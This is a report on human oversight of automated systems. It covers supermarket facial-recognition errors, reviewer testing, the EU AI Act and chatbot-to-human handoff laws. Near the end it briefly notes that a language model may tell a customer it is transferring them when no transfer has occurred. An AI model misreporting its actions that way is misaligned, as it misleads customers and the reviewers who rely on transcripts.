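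On 6 August, Matt Arnold was waiting for someone to approve his alcohol at a self-service checkout in East Dulwich when two managers told him they couldn't serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. He had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card, which thieves rarely do. The managers' behaviour looks like automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. In Asian Trader's *Sainsbury's pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Facewatch says that its technology was "not at fault" and that the store mishandled a correct alert. Sainsbury's also blamed human error.

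On his way out, Arnold saw his own face ringed in red on a monitor, which fits that account badly. The ring may have had an innocent explanation, such as staff marking him by hand, but the companies' statements do not mention it.

If the companies are right, both Sainsbury's failures happened after the alert and before staff acted on it, and the design of that step made them more likely. Alerts can stay visible on staff devices for up to an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*. If a supermarket has 14,000 visits a week and opens for 100 hours, about 140 people come in each hour. A manager who opens an alert late therefore has to pick one face out of many, and the person who triggered it may have left. Staff can also stop the wrong person when an alert is new. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* describes a woman whom staff stopped because the system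 had identified people walking in behind her.

Sainsbury's gave staff additional training after Rajah's ejection, Retail Gazette reports, and Arnold was ejected about six months later. The chain again responded with training, then suspended the system at East Dulwich, but kept to its plan to install it in about 150 more stores. The system was live in 55 stores in July, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). If the check fails as often in each new store as in the existing ones, the expansion will almost quadruple the number of wrongful ejections.

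In November, staff at a Sainsbury's store in Bromley escorted out Monia Indge, a woman with terminal cancer, and told her she was banned. They had confused her with someone the facial recognition system had flagged, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026). Gazzetta's Greek-language *Βρετανία* reports that Facewatch again said the system had flagged the right people, and that Sainsbury's apologised to Indge and another customer, Mr Sinkevych.

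Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, has compared three earlier errors with the more than 500,000 alerts the company sends each year. But a newspaper found those three errors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often staff approach the wrong person.

### What the reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues say that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to change it. In a shop, meeting these conditions depends on a few practical arrangements.

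The reviewer's screen should show the watchlist photograph, its date and the reason for the entry beside today's picture from the door. Today's picture also shows what the person is wearing, so a guard looking for someone in a green coat is less likely to approach a man with a similar face in a black one.

The 25 supermarkets in the Foodstuffs trial averaged one alert per store every three days, so a manager could easily spend two minutes checking each one. How a shop handles unchecked alerts matters more than the time checking takes. If an alert expires after ten minutes without a decision, the shop will miss some offenders, but nobody will act on an outdated picture.

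Staff should train on the system's known mistakes, with real examples where possible, such as alerts that confused two sisters, relied on a poor photograph, or concerned a listed man who left before the guard arrived. They should also learn which groups of people the cameras misidentify most often. Training has limits, though, because comparing strangers' faces is hard. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their training or length of service. A chain should therefore test how well its staff match faces and assign the checks to those who do it well.

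The reviewer also has to be free to reject an alert. Sooner or later, a manager will reject a correct alert and the offender will threaten a cashier. If the company then disciplines the manager, other managers will learn to confirm alerts when in doubt. The company can promise in writing not to discipline anyone for rejecting an alert in good faith, and it should not set targets for the number of people removed.

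Finally, the reviewer must decide before anyone acts. A guard who starts walking when the phone buzzes has already partly decided, and he will find it awkward to turn back with colleagues and customers watching. The reviewer should record a yes, with a name and time, before anyone moves. Whoever then approaches the shopper compares the picture with the person again and can still walk past.

### The two-person rule in EU law

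Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems. Vendors must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

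Remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement, has an extra rule. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers a supermarket that compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist, but not a gym door that only confirms a member's identity.

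The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the two-person check as disproportionate. Private shops can't use it. The two-person rule starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, and has the same exemption for older systems. The Act doesn't apply to British shops. Foodstuffs and Bunnings set their own two-person checks.

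A second reviewer catches more mistakes when the two reviewers judge the match separately. If each wrongly accepts 14% of false matches, as the passport officers did, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only about 2%. If the second reviewer sees that the first has said yes and goes along with half of those mistakes, the figure is 7%. In practice it will be higher than 2% even without copying, because the same strong resemblance can fool both reviewers. Adding a second reviewer also means rejecting more correct matches. If each reviewer rejects 5% of them, the two together will reject almost 10%.

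Three members of staff surrounded Rajah and two managers confronted Arnold, but those numbers do not establish how many people had compared the photographs. Recital 73 of the Act says that the two people may come from different organisations and that an automatic record of their checks could be enough. The two could therefore be a vendor's moderator and a shop manager.

Article 14 requires two people to confirm the match, but in Rajah's case, according to the companies, the system had correctly matched another man. Two reviewers could have confirmed that match as the rule requires, and the guard could still have approached Rajah. A shop also needs a rule that whoever approaches a shopper must first check that the shopper is the person in that day's picture.

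### What experiments show about reviewers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how often people accept wrong AI suggestions and what makes them more likely to do so. In their randomised experiment, cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accuracy earned extra money.

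In the experiment, having to supply the correction made participants less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Their attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors, while enthusiasts relied too much on the suggestions. The size of the effect may not carry over to shops, because no participant risked throwing out an innocent person, but extra effort probably discourages guards from rejecting wrong alerts too. If a guard can confirm an alert with one tap but has to fill in a form to reject it, he can save time by confirming it. Confirming and rejecting an alert should require the same short note.

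Experts can also be misled by an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI's help improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. This is close to the 6% to 11% reported in earlier medical research.

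Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's figure influenced the final estimates almost as much as the expert's own first judgement, though more experienced experts relied on it less. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had 28 participants and one task, but the pattern fits the findings Rosbach and colleagues cite from other specialties.

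Rosbach and colleagues could see the switches only because each expert had first judged the images alone. A shop reviewer can't do that, because the alert already includes the software's match. One way round this is to show her today's picture beside several watchlist photographs, only one of which the software matched, and let her answer "none of these". The other photographs need to look roughly similar, or the exercise is pointless. At the very least, the screen can hide the match score until she has answered.

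Oversight can also improve decisions when reviewers see a warning about the AI's possible bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to grant or refuse parole in invented cases based on American records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Decisions made with the chart showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than those people made alone, and slightly less than those made with recommendations but no chart.

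The charts were randomly generated, so participants could not have used them to tell which recommendations were biased. More likely, the warning made them think about bias in general, including their own. That is still useful to a shop, which could put a short reminder on alerts about groups that the cameras often confuse. It would have to check that staff still read the reminder after a month.

Most of these experiments are short, and boredom takes longer to set in. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share cases with colleagues both helped, but the doubt about whether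 any of it mattered remained. (They had good reason for it, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once.)

Reviewers of alerts are in much the same position if nobody tells them how a case turned out. It takes almost no effort to tell them each week, for example, that two of last week's rejections prevented a wrongful approach and one let a known offender through.

### Testing the people who check

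Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images. A shop can test the people who review its alerts in a similar way. It pairs photographs of volunteers who look alike, sends the pair to a reviewer as if it were a real alert, and records whether she rejects it. As soon as she answers, she sees on the screen that it was a test. A test alert should never show a real shopper, because that could lead to another wrongful ejection.

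A reviewer who rejects 34 of 40 planted false alerts has caught 85% of them. With so few trials, her true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. That range is narrow enough to identify someone who confirms every alert, but too wide to rank colleagues. A store with one real alert every three days can plant one false alert a week, and a chain can pool results across its stores.

The shop should plant some correct alerts too. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would get full marks.

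Many companies look instead at the override rate, the share of alerts that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Three invented shops each had 200 real alerts last year:

| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| False alerts that staff rejected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct alerts that staff rejected | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
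| Innocent people whom staff approached | 0 | 60 | 20 |

The dashboards at shops A, B and C show the same rejection rate for different reasons. Shop A has a good system and attentive staff. Shop B has poor cameras, and its staff miss three-quarters of the false alerts. Shop C's staff reject only alerts they should have accepted. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because nearly all the alerts may be right or the manager may be tapping "confirm" without looking.

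Planted alerts separate the two explanations. Let *r* be the override rate on real alerts, *c* the share of planted false alerts that staff reject, and *w* the share of planted correct alerts that they reject. Then

share of real alerts that are false = (*r* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*).

At Shop B, tests would give a *c* of 25% and a *w* of zero, so the share is 10% ÷ 25%, or 40%. The owner now knows that both the cameras and the staff need attention. The formula is unreliable when *c* and *w* are nearly equal, which happens when the reviewer can't tell false alerts from correct ones.

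If the planted alerts are easier to judge than real ones, *c* comes out too high and the estimate makes the cameras look better than they are. How often planted alerts appear can also affect *c*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who gets many planted false alerts may therefore catch more false alerts than usual. That would inflate *c*, but it is also a reason to keep running the test.

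The shop also needs a drill, because the on-screen tests above end before anyone looks for the shopper and would not have caught the Sainsbury's failures. One volunteer on a test watchlist walks in, sets off an alert and goes to the far end of the store. Another volunteer of similar age and build stands at a checkout. The owner notes which volunteer staff approach and how many minutes after the alert.

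### Can a human check make things worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such checks can do damage even when everyone means well. He surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and found that people mostly cannot do the tasks the policies assign them, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the false assurance of oversight lets governments adopt algorithms that would otherwise be too flawed or contentious to use, and blame the human overseer when something fails.

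Green wrote about governments, but his argument also fits the shops well. When Sainsbury's apologised to Arnold, it reassured customers in the same statement that a trained manager reviews every match, even though that review was what had failed.

He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

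Some of the replies accept most of this. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. He would design institutions to guard against this, with decisions by more than one person, limited terms, openness and a second group to check the overseers. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat the person who reviews single outputs as one of three layers. The second is people who track the totals over weeks and can retrain or redesign the system, and the third is enforcement of the law and contracts. In the supermarket, the manager might catch one false match, but only the owner, looking at a month of them, can raise the threshold.

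A more practical reply is that removing the check helps nobody if the system will run anyway. Staff in the Foodstuffs trial did not confirm almost a third of the alerts. If they had acted on every alert, they would have made many more wrongful approaches than the nine the evaluator counted.

Green is right, however, about the order in which to decide. A deployer should use its measured catch rate to work out the harm before it relies on the check to justify the system. The invented supermarket's cameras raised 14 false alerts a week. If reviewers catch 85% of them, staff will still approach about 109 innocent people a year, and if reviewers catch half, staff will approach 364. If the signer of the impact assessment finds 109 unacceptable, the deployer should change or drop the system, because writing "a trained person reviews every alert" does not reduce the number.

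### When there is no time to ask first

Some decisions cannot wait for a reviewer. A card payment needs an answer within a second or two. A thief can empty an account in minutes, and malicious software can spread from one hacked computer to a whole office while the security team is asleep. In these cases the AI system has to act alone, so people can only set its limits beforehand and examine its actions afterwards. This is tolerable provided that someone can undo the action, the action expires unless a person renews it, and a person reviews it soon.

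Under the first requirement, the software may hold a payment but not close the account, and it may disconnect a computer from the network but not erase it. The disconnected computer should keep one channel open to the security team so that they can inspect it remotely.

Reversing an action does not always repair the harm. Releasing a frozen payment does not help a tenant who has already lost the flat. Before launch, the owner should list the cases where even a short interruption is dangerous and arrange for those to go to a person immediately, at any hour. A bank might let a customer whose account is frozen withdraw a small sum for food, and a hospital should not let software disconnect the machines that control patients' drugs.

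A time limit on blocks deals with cases that everyone has forgotten. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 extra hours while it makes enquiries. Without a limit, a block can last much longer, as it did for the Co-operative Bank customer whose account stayed frozen for 20 days.

If a freeze ends automatically, criminals can wait for the review queue to get long. For the riskiest cases, a manager should therefore be able to extend the freeze, giving a reason each time. But a queue that long is itself a fault. Suppose the software freezes 200 accounts a day and each review takes 20 minutes. One person can do 21 reviews in seven working hours, so the bank needs ten reviewers. With eight, the backlog grows by 32 customers a day and reaches 960 after 30 days. A time limit forces the bank to fix a backlog that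 otherwise only those customers would notice, either by hiring two more reviewers or by freezing fewer accounts.

Reviewers should start with the cases where waiting does the most harm, so a customer whose rent is due comes before one with a second account elsewhere. They may be more reluctant to reverse a block than to reject a proposed one, because reversing it means admitting that the bank has already hurt someone. The bank can also test reviewers here by adding files it knows to be innocent to the queue and counting how many they release.

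The software also needs a limit on how much it can do before a person reviews its actions. One bad rule can block every customer who shops at a particular petrol station, or disconnect 3,000 computers in an afternoon. A company might let its security software isolate five machines an hour on its own, then require the person on call to approve the sixth. That approval takes a few minutes during a real attack, so the call has to reach someone who will answer.

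## Giving customers a route to a person

A handoff is the transfer of a customer from an automated system to a person. Until recently, most companies could decide whether to offer one and how long it took. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Rick Chavez Zbur, a member of the California State Assembly, phoned a pharmacy about his mother's medicine. He was on hold for so long that he drove there, still on the call, and showed the staff that he had been waiting for four hours, according to ABC 10's *California Bill Proposes a 5-Minute Limit on Customer Service Hold Times* (2026). Zbur's office (2026) argues that such delays can affect people's access to medicines, travel and utilities.

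### What California requires from January

Zbur's bill, AB 1609, became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million a year in gross revenue across the United States, including those based outside California. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, gives them these main duties:

- During regular customer-service hours, they must offer a simple way to ask for a person on every channel they use to serve customers. A menu option or a commonly understood command is enough.
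- They must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give her a specific time within one business day when a person will call.
- Once she is connected, they must try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and her total waiting time to an hour.
- They may not present a chatbot as human, and must say that it isn't if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

Pharmacies can return a call within one business hour instead. The 15-minute limit does not apply to email, web forms or voicemail, and the law excuses delays caused by emergencies and outages.

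A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, but National Law Review warns that customers may still be able to rely on a violation when suing under California's Unfair Competition Law.

Companies meet the "good faith" standard by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance, so one late connection is not automatically a violation.

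The law also counts only California residents as customers, judged by the account address, so it doesn't help a person waiting for a blocked transfer from someone else's bank. It excludes services with a free option, so a user locked out of a free social media account may have no right to reach a person. And it doesn't require the person who answers to have the power to fix the problem.

Companies with no phone line on 1 January 2027 don't have to add one if customers can promptly reach a person in another way. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* gives the cut-off as 1 January 2026, which was the date in the June draft. Under the later date, a company that closes its phone line in December 2026 apparently doesn't have to reopen it.

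Earlier drafts were stricter. The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that the limit started at five minutes and companies would have needed a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a version that entitled customers to a wait estimate and a choice of text, email or phone. The final law requires none of this, but a deployer can still offer it, and the estimate costs very little.

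### New York City, the EU and Spain

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| New York City | Proposal | Companies serving consumers in the city, with some exceptions | None |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | Applies through national laws since 19 June 2026 | Firms selling financial services at a distance | None |
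| Spain, Law 10/2025 | In force; companies have until late December 2026 to adapt | Large companies and providers of basic services | Three minutes, for 95% of requests |

On 20 October 2026, New York City's consumer agency proposed a rule requiring any automated system that serves customers to offer a single-step route to a person, such as a button or a voice command. Customers would not have to justify their request, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). A company without such a route would be presumed to be deceiving its customers unless it proved otherwise, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 after that.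 The rule would apply to companies of any size, but not to airlines or national banks, which answer to federal regulators.

The proposal has no 15-minute limit but would require more evidence than California does. Companies would have to log whether they offered a transfer in each conversation, whether the customer used it, and what happened next, and keep those logs for three years. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) still listed the rule as a proposal on 26 November. Sundaram and National Law Review date the public hearing to 19 November, while The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline. A company that wants to comment should check the city's own page.

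The EU directive covers contracts for financial services such as loans and insurance. If the firm uses online tools such as a chatbot, a consumer can ask for a person before signing and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The person must use the language of the information the firm gave before the contract. A customer whose bank has frozen her account seems to have a justified case, but the directive doesn't define the term, and national courts may read it differently.

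Spain's law forbids companies from relying only on automated answering. Its three-minute target for reaching a person is much shorter than California's limit, so a company that serves both places needs noticeably more staff to meet it.

### When the chatbot should hand over

A customer who asks for a person should get one, but many people who need one never ask. The deployer therefore has to give the chatbot other triggers as well. These are invented rules for the headphone shop:

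| Trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| She asks for a person | Transfer her at the first request, in any common wording, without asking why |
| The bot keeps failing | Offer a person after two failed answers to the same question, or if she comes back about it within 72 hours |
| She is distressed | Offer a person when she describes a crisis or says that she can't cope |
| Money is at stake | A person decides before the bot refuses a refund of more than £50 |
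| Safety is at stake | Ring the person on call at once, for example if the headphones' battery is smoking or someone threatens a driver |

Many bots respond to a customer's first request for a person with "I can help with that! What's the problem?" This loses customers who have already explained the problem twice. The bot can ask what the request is about to choose the right queue, but it should place the customer in a queue first and ask while they wait.

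According to PYMNTS, Salesforce says its AI agent can offer to connect a customer to a person if the problem isn't resolved within a fixed time. The number of failed answers is usually a better trigger than elapsed time. A customer who types slowly may be doing fine after ten minutes, while one who has received the same wrong answer twice in 40 seconds needs help now.

Distress is the hardest trigger to set. Software that guesses anger from a caller's voice will misread some people, and in the EU it may count as emotion recognition, which brings extra duties. The shop can start with what customers say. A customer who writes that she is in hospital and can't post the headphones back needs someone who can make an exception, even if her message is calm.

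The route also has to work for people without an account. If the bot asks for an order number before it offers to connect them to a person, it shuts out a neighbour who received a parcel by mistake and someone whose card was used fraudulently to pay for it. Both need an option such as "I'm not a customer".

### What reaches the person, and what the person may decide

The member of staff who takes over should see the whole conversation, the order, the result of any identity check, and what the bot promised or refused. A short summary saves time, but the bot writes it and can leave out an important fact, so the customer should be able to read and correct it before the transfer. The summary should include only details relevant to the case.

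Vendors already offer much of this. Salesforce says that staff open the same console its AI used. Genesys, which makes call-centre software, says its virtual agent can verify a caller and pass on the full history. A buyer should ask to see this work with its own order system, because the history is most likely to be lost in a transfer between two companies' products.

Pricing can discourage vendors from passing customers to a person. PYMNTS reports that another vendor, Zendesk, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. The deployer then doesn't pay twice for the same customer, but the vendor earns nothing from conversations its bot hands over, so it has a reason to make handoffs rarer. The deployer should therefore control the handoff triggers itself.

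Reaching a person is of little use if that person can only repeat the policy the bot has already quoted. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, raises this concern about New York City's rule, saying that staff who must follow a script or lack authority may not solve anything, National Law Review reports. A right to speak to a person doesn't guarantee that the person can make a decision, so the deployer has to grant that authority separately, in writing.

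At the headphone shop, anyone who takes a handoff might be allowed to refund up to £150, extend the return period by 14 days and honour whatever the bot told the customer, as Air Canada eventually had to. They should also be able to override a refusal by the fraud software, or reach someone on the same shift who can. If every exception needs a manager who works mornings, customers who reach a person in the evening will find that the person can't change the automated decision.

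### What happens out of hours

AB 1609 requires companies to provide a person only during regular business hours. New York City's rule would let companies offer another way to reach a person when nobody is available or the wait is unreasonable, such as their opening hours, a phone number, an email address or a message box with a deadline for the reply. Even a message box can be an improvement. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* quotes a public comment on the rule from someone who had shouted at an automated phone system for more than four minutes and only wanted to leave a voicemail.

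When the headphone shop's bot takes a customer's details at nine in the evening, it should tell her that staff are back at eight, let her choose a time for a call and give her a reference number. It should also pause any deadline she has to meet. If her return period ends at midnight, the shop has to treat her request at nine as a claim made in time, because the shop is responsible for the delay.

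Some requests can't wait until staff start at eight, such as a frozen bank card, a theft in progress, or a gas smell reported to a heating company. These cases are few enough for one or two people on call to handle, if the triggers are narrow and staff check each morning which requests the bot left in the ordinary queue.

### How many staff does it need?

Suppose a retailer gets 90 requests an hour to speak to a person, and each takes eight minutes. That is 720 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 12 people busy. But with exactly 12 staff, the queue would grow without limit, because requests arrive in bunches and staff can't use idle time from a quiet spell to handle the next rush.

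Call centres estimate waits with a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. Let *a* be the number of people the work would keep busy (here 12), *N* the number of staff and *s* the minutes each request takes. If *N* is greater than *a*, the chance that a customer has to wait at all is

C = A ÷ (A + S),

where A = (*a*ᴺ ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *a*), and S is the sum of *a*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. The chance of waiting longer than *t* minutes is C × e^(−(*N* − *a*) × *t* ÷ *s*). For this retailer, it gives:

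| Staff | Average wait | Wait over 15 minutes | Over 3 minutes | Over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5 min 38 s | 11% | 48% | 66% |
| 14 | 1 min 56 s | 1% | 23% | 43% |
| 15 | 51 s | 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 16 | 25 s | Almost none | 5% | 16% |
| 17 | 12 s | Almost none | 2% | 9% |

One extra staff member cuts the share of customers who wait more than 15 minutes from 11% to 1%. Meeting Spain's target takes 16 staff. The last column is based on a much older type of rule. New York State's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 16 § 890.90* requires most cable television companies to answer 90% of calls within 30 seconds, which would take 17 staff here.

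With 13 staff and a ten-hour day, about 97 of the 900 customers would wait too long. AB 1609 doesn't specify whether each late connection is a separate violation. If so, a single day could cost up to $965,000. The good-faith provision makes a penalty that large unlikely, but a company that knowingly plans for 97 late connections a day, without offering appointments, will struggle to show that it designed its staffing to comply.

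The planned 14 staff can finish 105 requests an hour, so if 120 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 15 people an hour. After two hours, about 30 extra people are waiting, and the last of them will wait around 17 minutes. Once requests fall to 90 an hour, staff need another two hours to clear the backlog. Keeping late connections near 1% at 120 requests an hour would take 18 staff. It is cheaper to offer those 30 customers a booked call in the quiet part of the afternoon, which California's law allows.

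These figures include only people who are at their desks. If breaks, training and sickness take up 30% of paid time, the retailer needs 20 people on the rota to have 14 answering. The formula also works only if every agent can handle every request. If only three speak Portuguese, the Portuguese queue needs its own calculation, and small queues need proportionally more spare staff.

It also assumes that nobody gives up. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone asked, said they would wait 11 minutes or longer. People may not behave on hold as they say they would in a survey, but a company that takes fourteen minutes to connect customers would meet the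 legal limit and probably lose most of them first. It should count everyone who hangs up as a failed handoff, because otherwise its average wait will look better when more people give up.

### How routes fail, and how to test them

Most failures are easy to find if someone from outside the project tries to reach a person. The tests should run at the busiest hour of the week as well as on a quiet morning:

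| Failure | Test | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The option is hidden | Ask ten people who have never used the bot to reach a person, some on a phone and some with a screen reader | Anyone needs more than one step |
| The bot goes round in a loop | Ask something it can't answer, then type "agent", "real person" and "can I talk to somoene" | It returns to the menu or asks again what the problem is |
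| Staff have no authority | Send in a case that deserves an exception, such as a refund the bot wrongly refused | The first person can neither grant it nor reach someone who can |
| The transfer loses the history | Tell the bot which earpiece is broken, then see whether the person knows | The customer has to explain again |

Test customers will miss some faults, so the owner also needs the logs. New York City's proposed records would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or got another route. They would not show whether the person then corrected the charge, as Chatbots Behaving Badly points out. A deployer can add that as one more column. In an invented week, 300 customers ask for a person:

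| Stage | Customers |
|---|---|
| Asked for a person | 300 |
| The bot understood the first time | 285 |
| Connected within 15 minutes or given an appointment | 260 |
| Actually spoke to someone | 240 |
| The first person settled the problem | 168 |

The company could report that it met the time limit for 87% of requests, although it settled only 56% of the problems at the first attempt. The largest drop is between the last two rows, where 72 people spoke to someone who couldn't help. The company should review what its staff have the authority to do before it hires anyone.

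New York City would also make companies count conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. This count is harder to manipulate than a resolution rate, because a customer who comes back two days later was probably not helped. It still leaves out customers who gave up for good, so the owner should call a few customers each week and ask whether they were helped.

### Do AI agents hand over when they should?

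There is little public evidence on this. Under30CEO reports that New York City's announcement cited older research by the consultancy Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's models probably do better on both, but the gap is still a good reason to hand billing disputes to a person earlier. The figures don't show how many customers with unresolved problems reached a person.

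Standard tests of AI agents can miss this as well. The widely used τ-bench has an agent serve simulated airline or shop customers, then checks whether the bookings or orders end up correct. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking unchanged. The score didn't distinguish between explaining the refusal, passing the customer to a person and going silent, though the difference would matter a great deal to the customer. This flaw in the scoring doesn't show how well current agents behave, but it means a buyer can't take a high score as proof of good handoffs.

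A deployer can measure its own bot in a few days. Two experienced members of staff read 200 past conversations and mark the point, if any, at which a person should have taken over. Staff then replay the customers' side to the bot. Suppose 60 conversations needed a person and the results are as follows:

| | Bot handed over | Bot carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a person | 45 | 15 |
| Didn't need one | 14 | 126 |

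The bot was right about whether to hand off the customer in 171 of 200 conversations, or about 86%, but it did not hand off a quarter of the customers who needed a person. The owner should review each of the 15 missed handoffs, then compare them with the 14 needless ones using the weights already set for each topic.

A check on whether customers can reach a person has to include the staff queue as well as the chat. A language model can write "I'm connecting you to a colleague" when no transfer has taken place, and a reviewer who reads only the transcript will count that as a success.

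### What businesses object to

The California Chamber of Commerce and 18 other trade groups opposed AB 1609 in June. Their letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), argues that rigid time limits push staff to put speed before care, which leads to stress and mistakes.

The staffing formula supports their point about the incentive to rush. If the retailer with 13 staff shortens each conversation from eight minutes to seven, the share of customers who wait over 15 minutes falls from 11% to about 0.2%, a bigger improvement than hiring a fourteenth person would bring. A manager under pressure to meet the limit will quickly notice this. But if one rushed conversation in eight leaves the problem unsolved and leads to another, requests rise to about 103 an hour and the saved time is lost. The company can protect its staff by setting no target for call length and judging the team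 on repeat contacts.

The security objection is partly about phones. CalChamber says that checking who owns an account often takes documents and extra steps that digital tools handle better, and PYMNTS summarises CalChamber's case as saying that phone calls raise security risks. A fraudster who can't get past a login may well try to talk a hurried employee into changing the password. However, the law doesn't require a company without a phone line to open one, and a person in a secure chat counts. Companies that do take calls can have customers confirm their identity in the app while they wait. They can also let the person who answers stop a payment at once but require a second check before anyone changes the account's address or bank details, because stopping a payment for an impostor does much less damage than redirecting one.

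Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem, Infobae reports. His question is a fair one for the city's ban on repeatedly giving customers irrelevant or wrong answers, since a company and its customer may disagree about how useful an answer was. This is less of a problem for the transfer rule, because anyone can check whether a transfer button works.

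Levitin also warns that compliance may raise prices. If staff cost the retailer £25 an hour, the fourteenth person adds about 28p to the cost of each request. A company that has nobody answering now would pay for all 14, or about £3.90 per request, and would probably pass some of that on to customers. Whether it is worth paying depends on what those customers lose now. Companies that hide the option of reaching a person have the least information about those losses.

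The lawmakers accepted some objections. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the original five-minute limit too rigid, and the final law allows 15. The law also excuses outages and counts booked calls as compliance, as CalChamber had asked, though CalChamber wanted 48 hours for the booked calls. CalChamber also asked whether the person a customer reaches must be qualified to solve the problem, which the final text doesn't settle.

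CalChamber also says in its letter that a fixed limit makes it harder to prioritize urgent cases. Booking calls mostly solves this problem. When 30 people are waiting, the headphone shop can immediately speak to the customer whose battery is smoking and offer a call at ten the next morning to the customer asking about the return period.

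## Contesting a decision and putting it right

An agent authorised to refund £150 can settle most of the headphone shop's mistakes during the call. An appeal, in which an affected person asks a human to reconsider a decision already made, takes more work. Somebody has to find the record behind the decision, judge whether the decision was right, and correct every copy of the record if it wasn't, which a call handler without access to the watchlist can't do.

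A man whom a guard has sent out of a supermarket may have no order number or login to quote, because he pays cash or has never shopped there before. The company may have a record of his face but not his name, so staff can't look him up by name. He also has to guess whether the shop, the guard's employer or the software company made the mistake.

Researchers call the ability to reverse an automated decision "recourse". Ji (2026) explains in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that much of this research is about what people could change about themselves to get a better result. For example, a refused borrower might pay off a credit card and apply again. But an innocent shopper has nothing to change, because the mistake is in the company's records or its staff's judgement.

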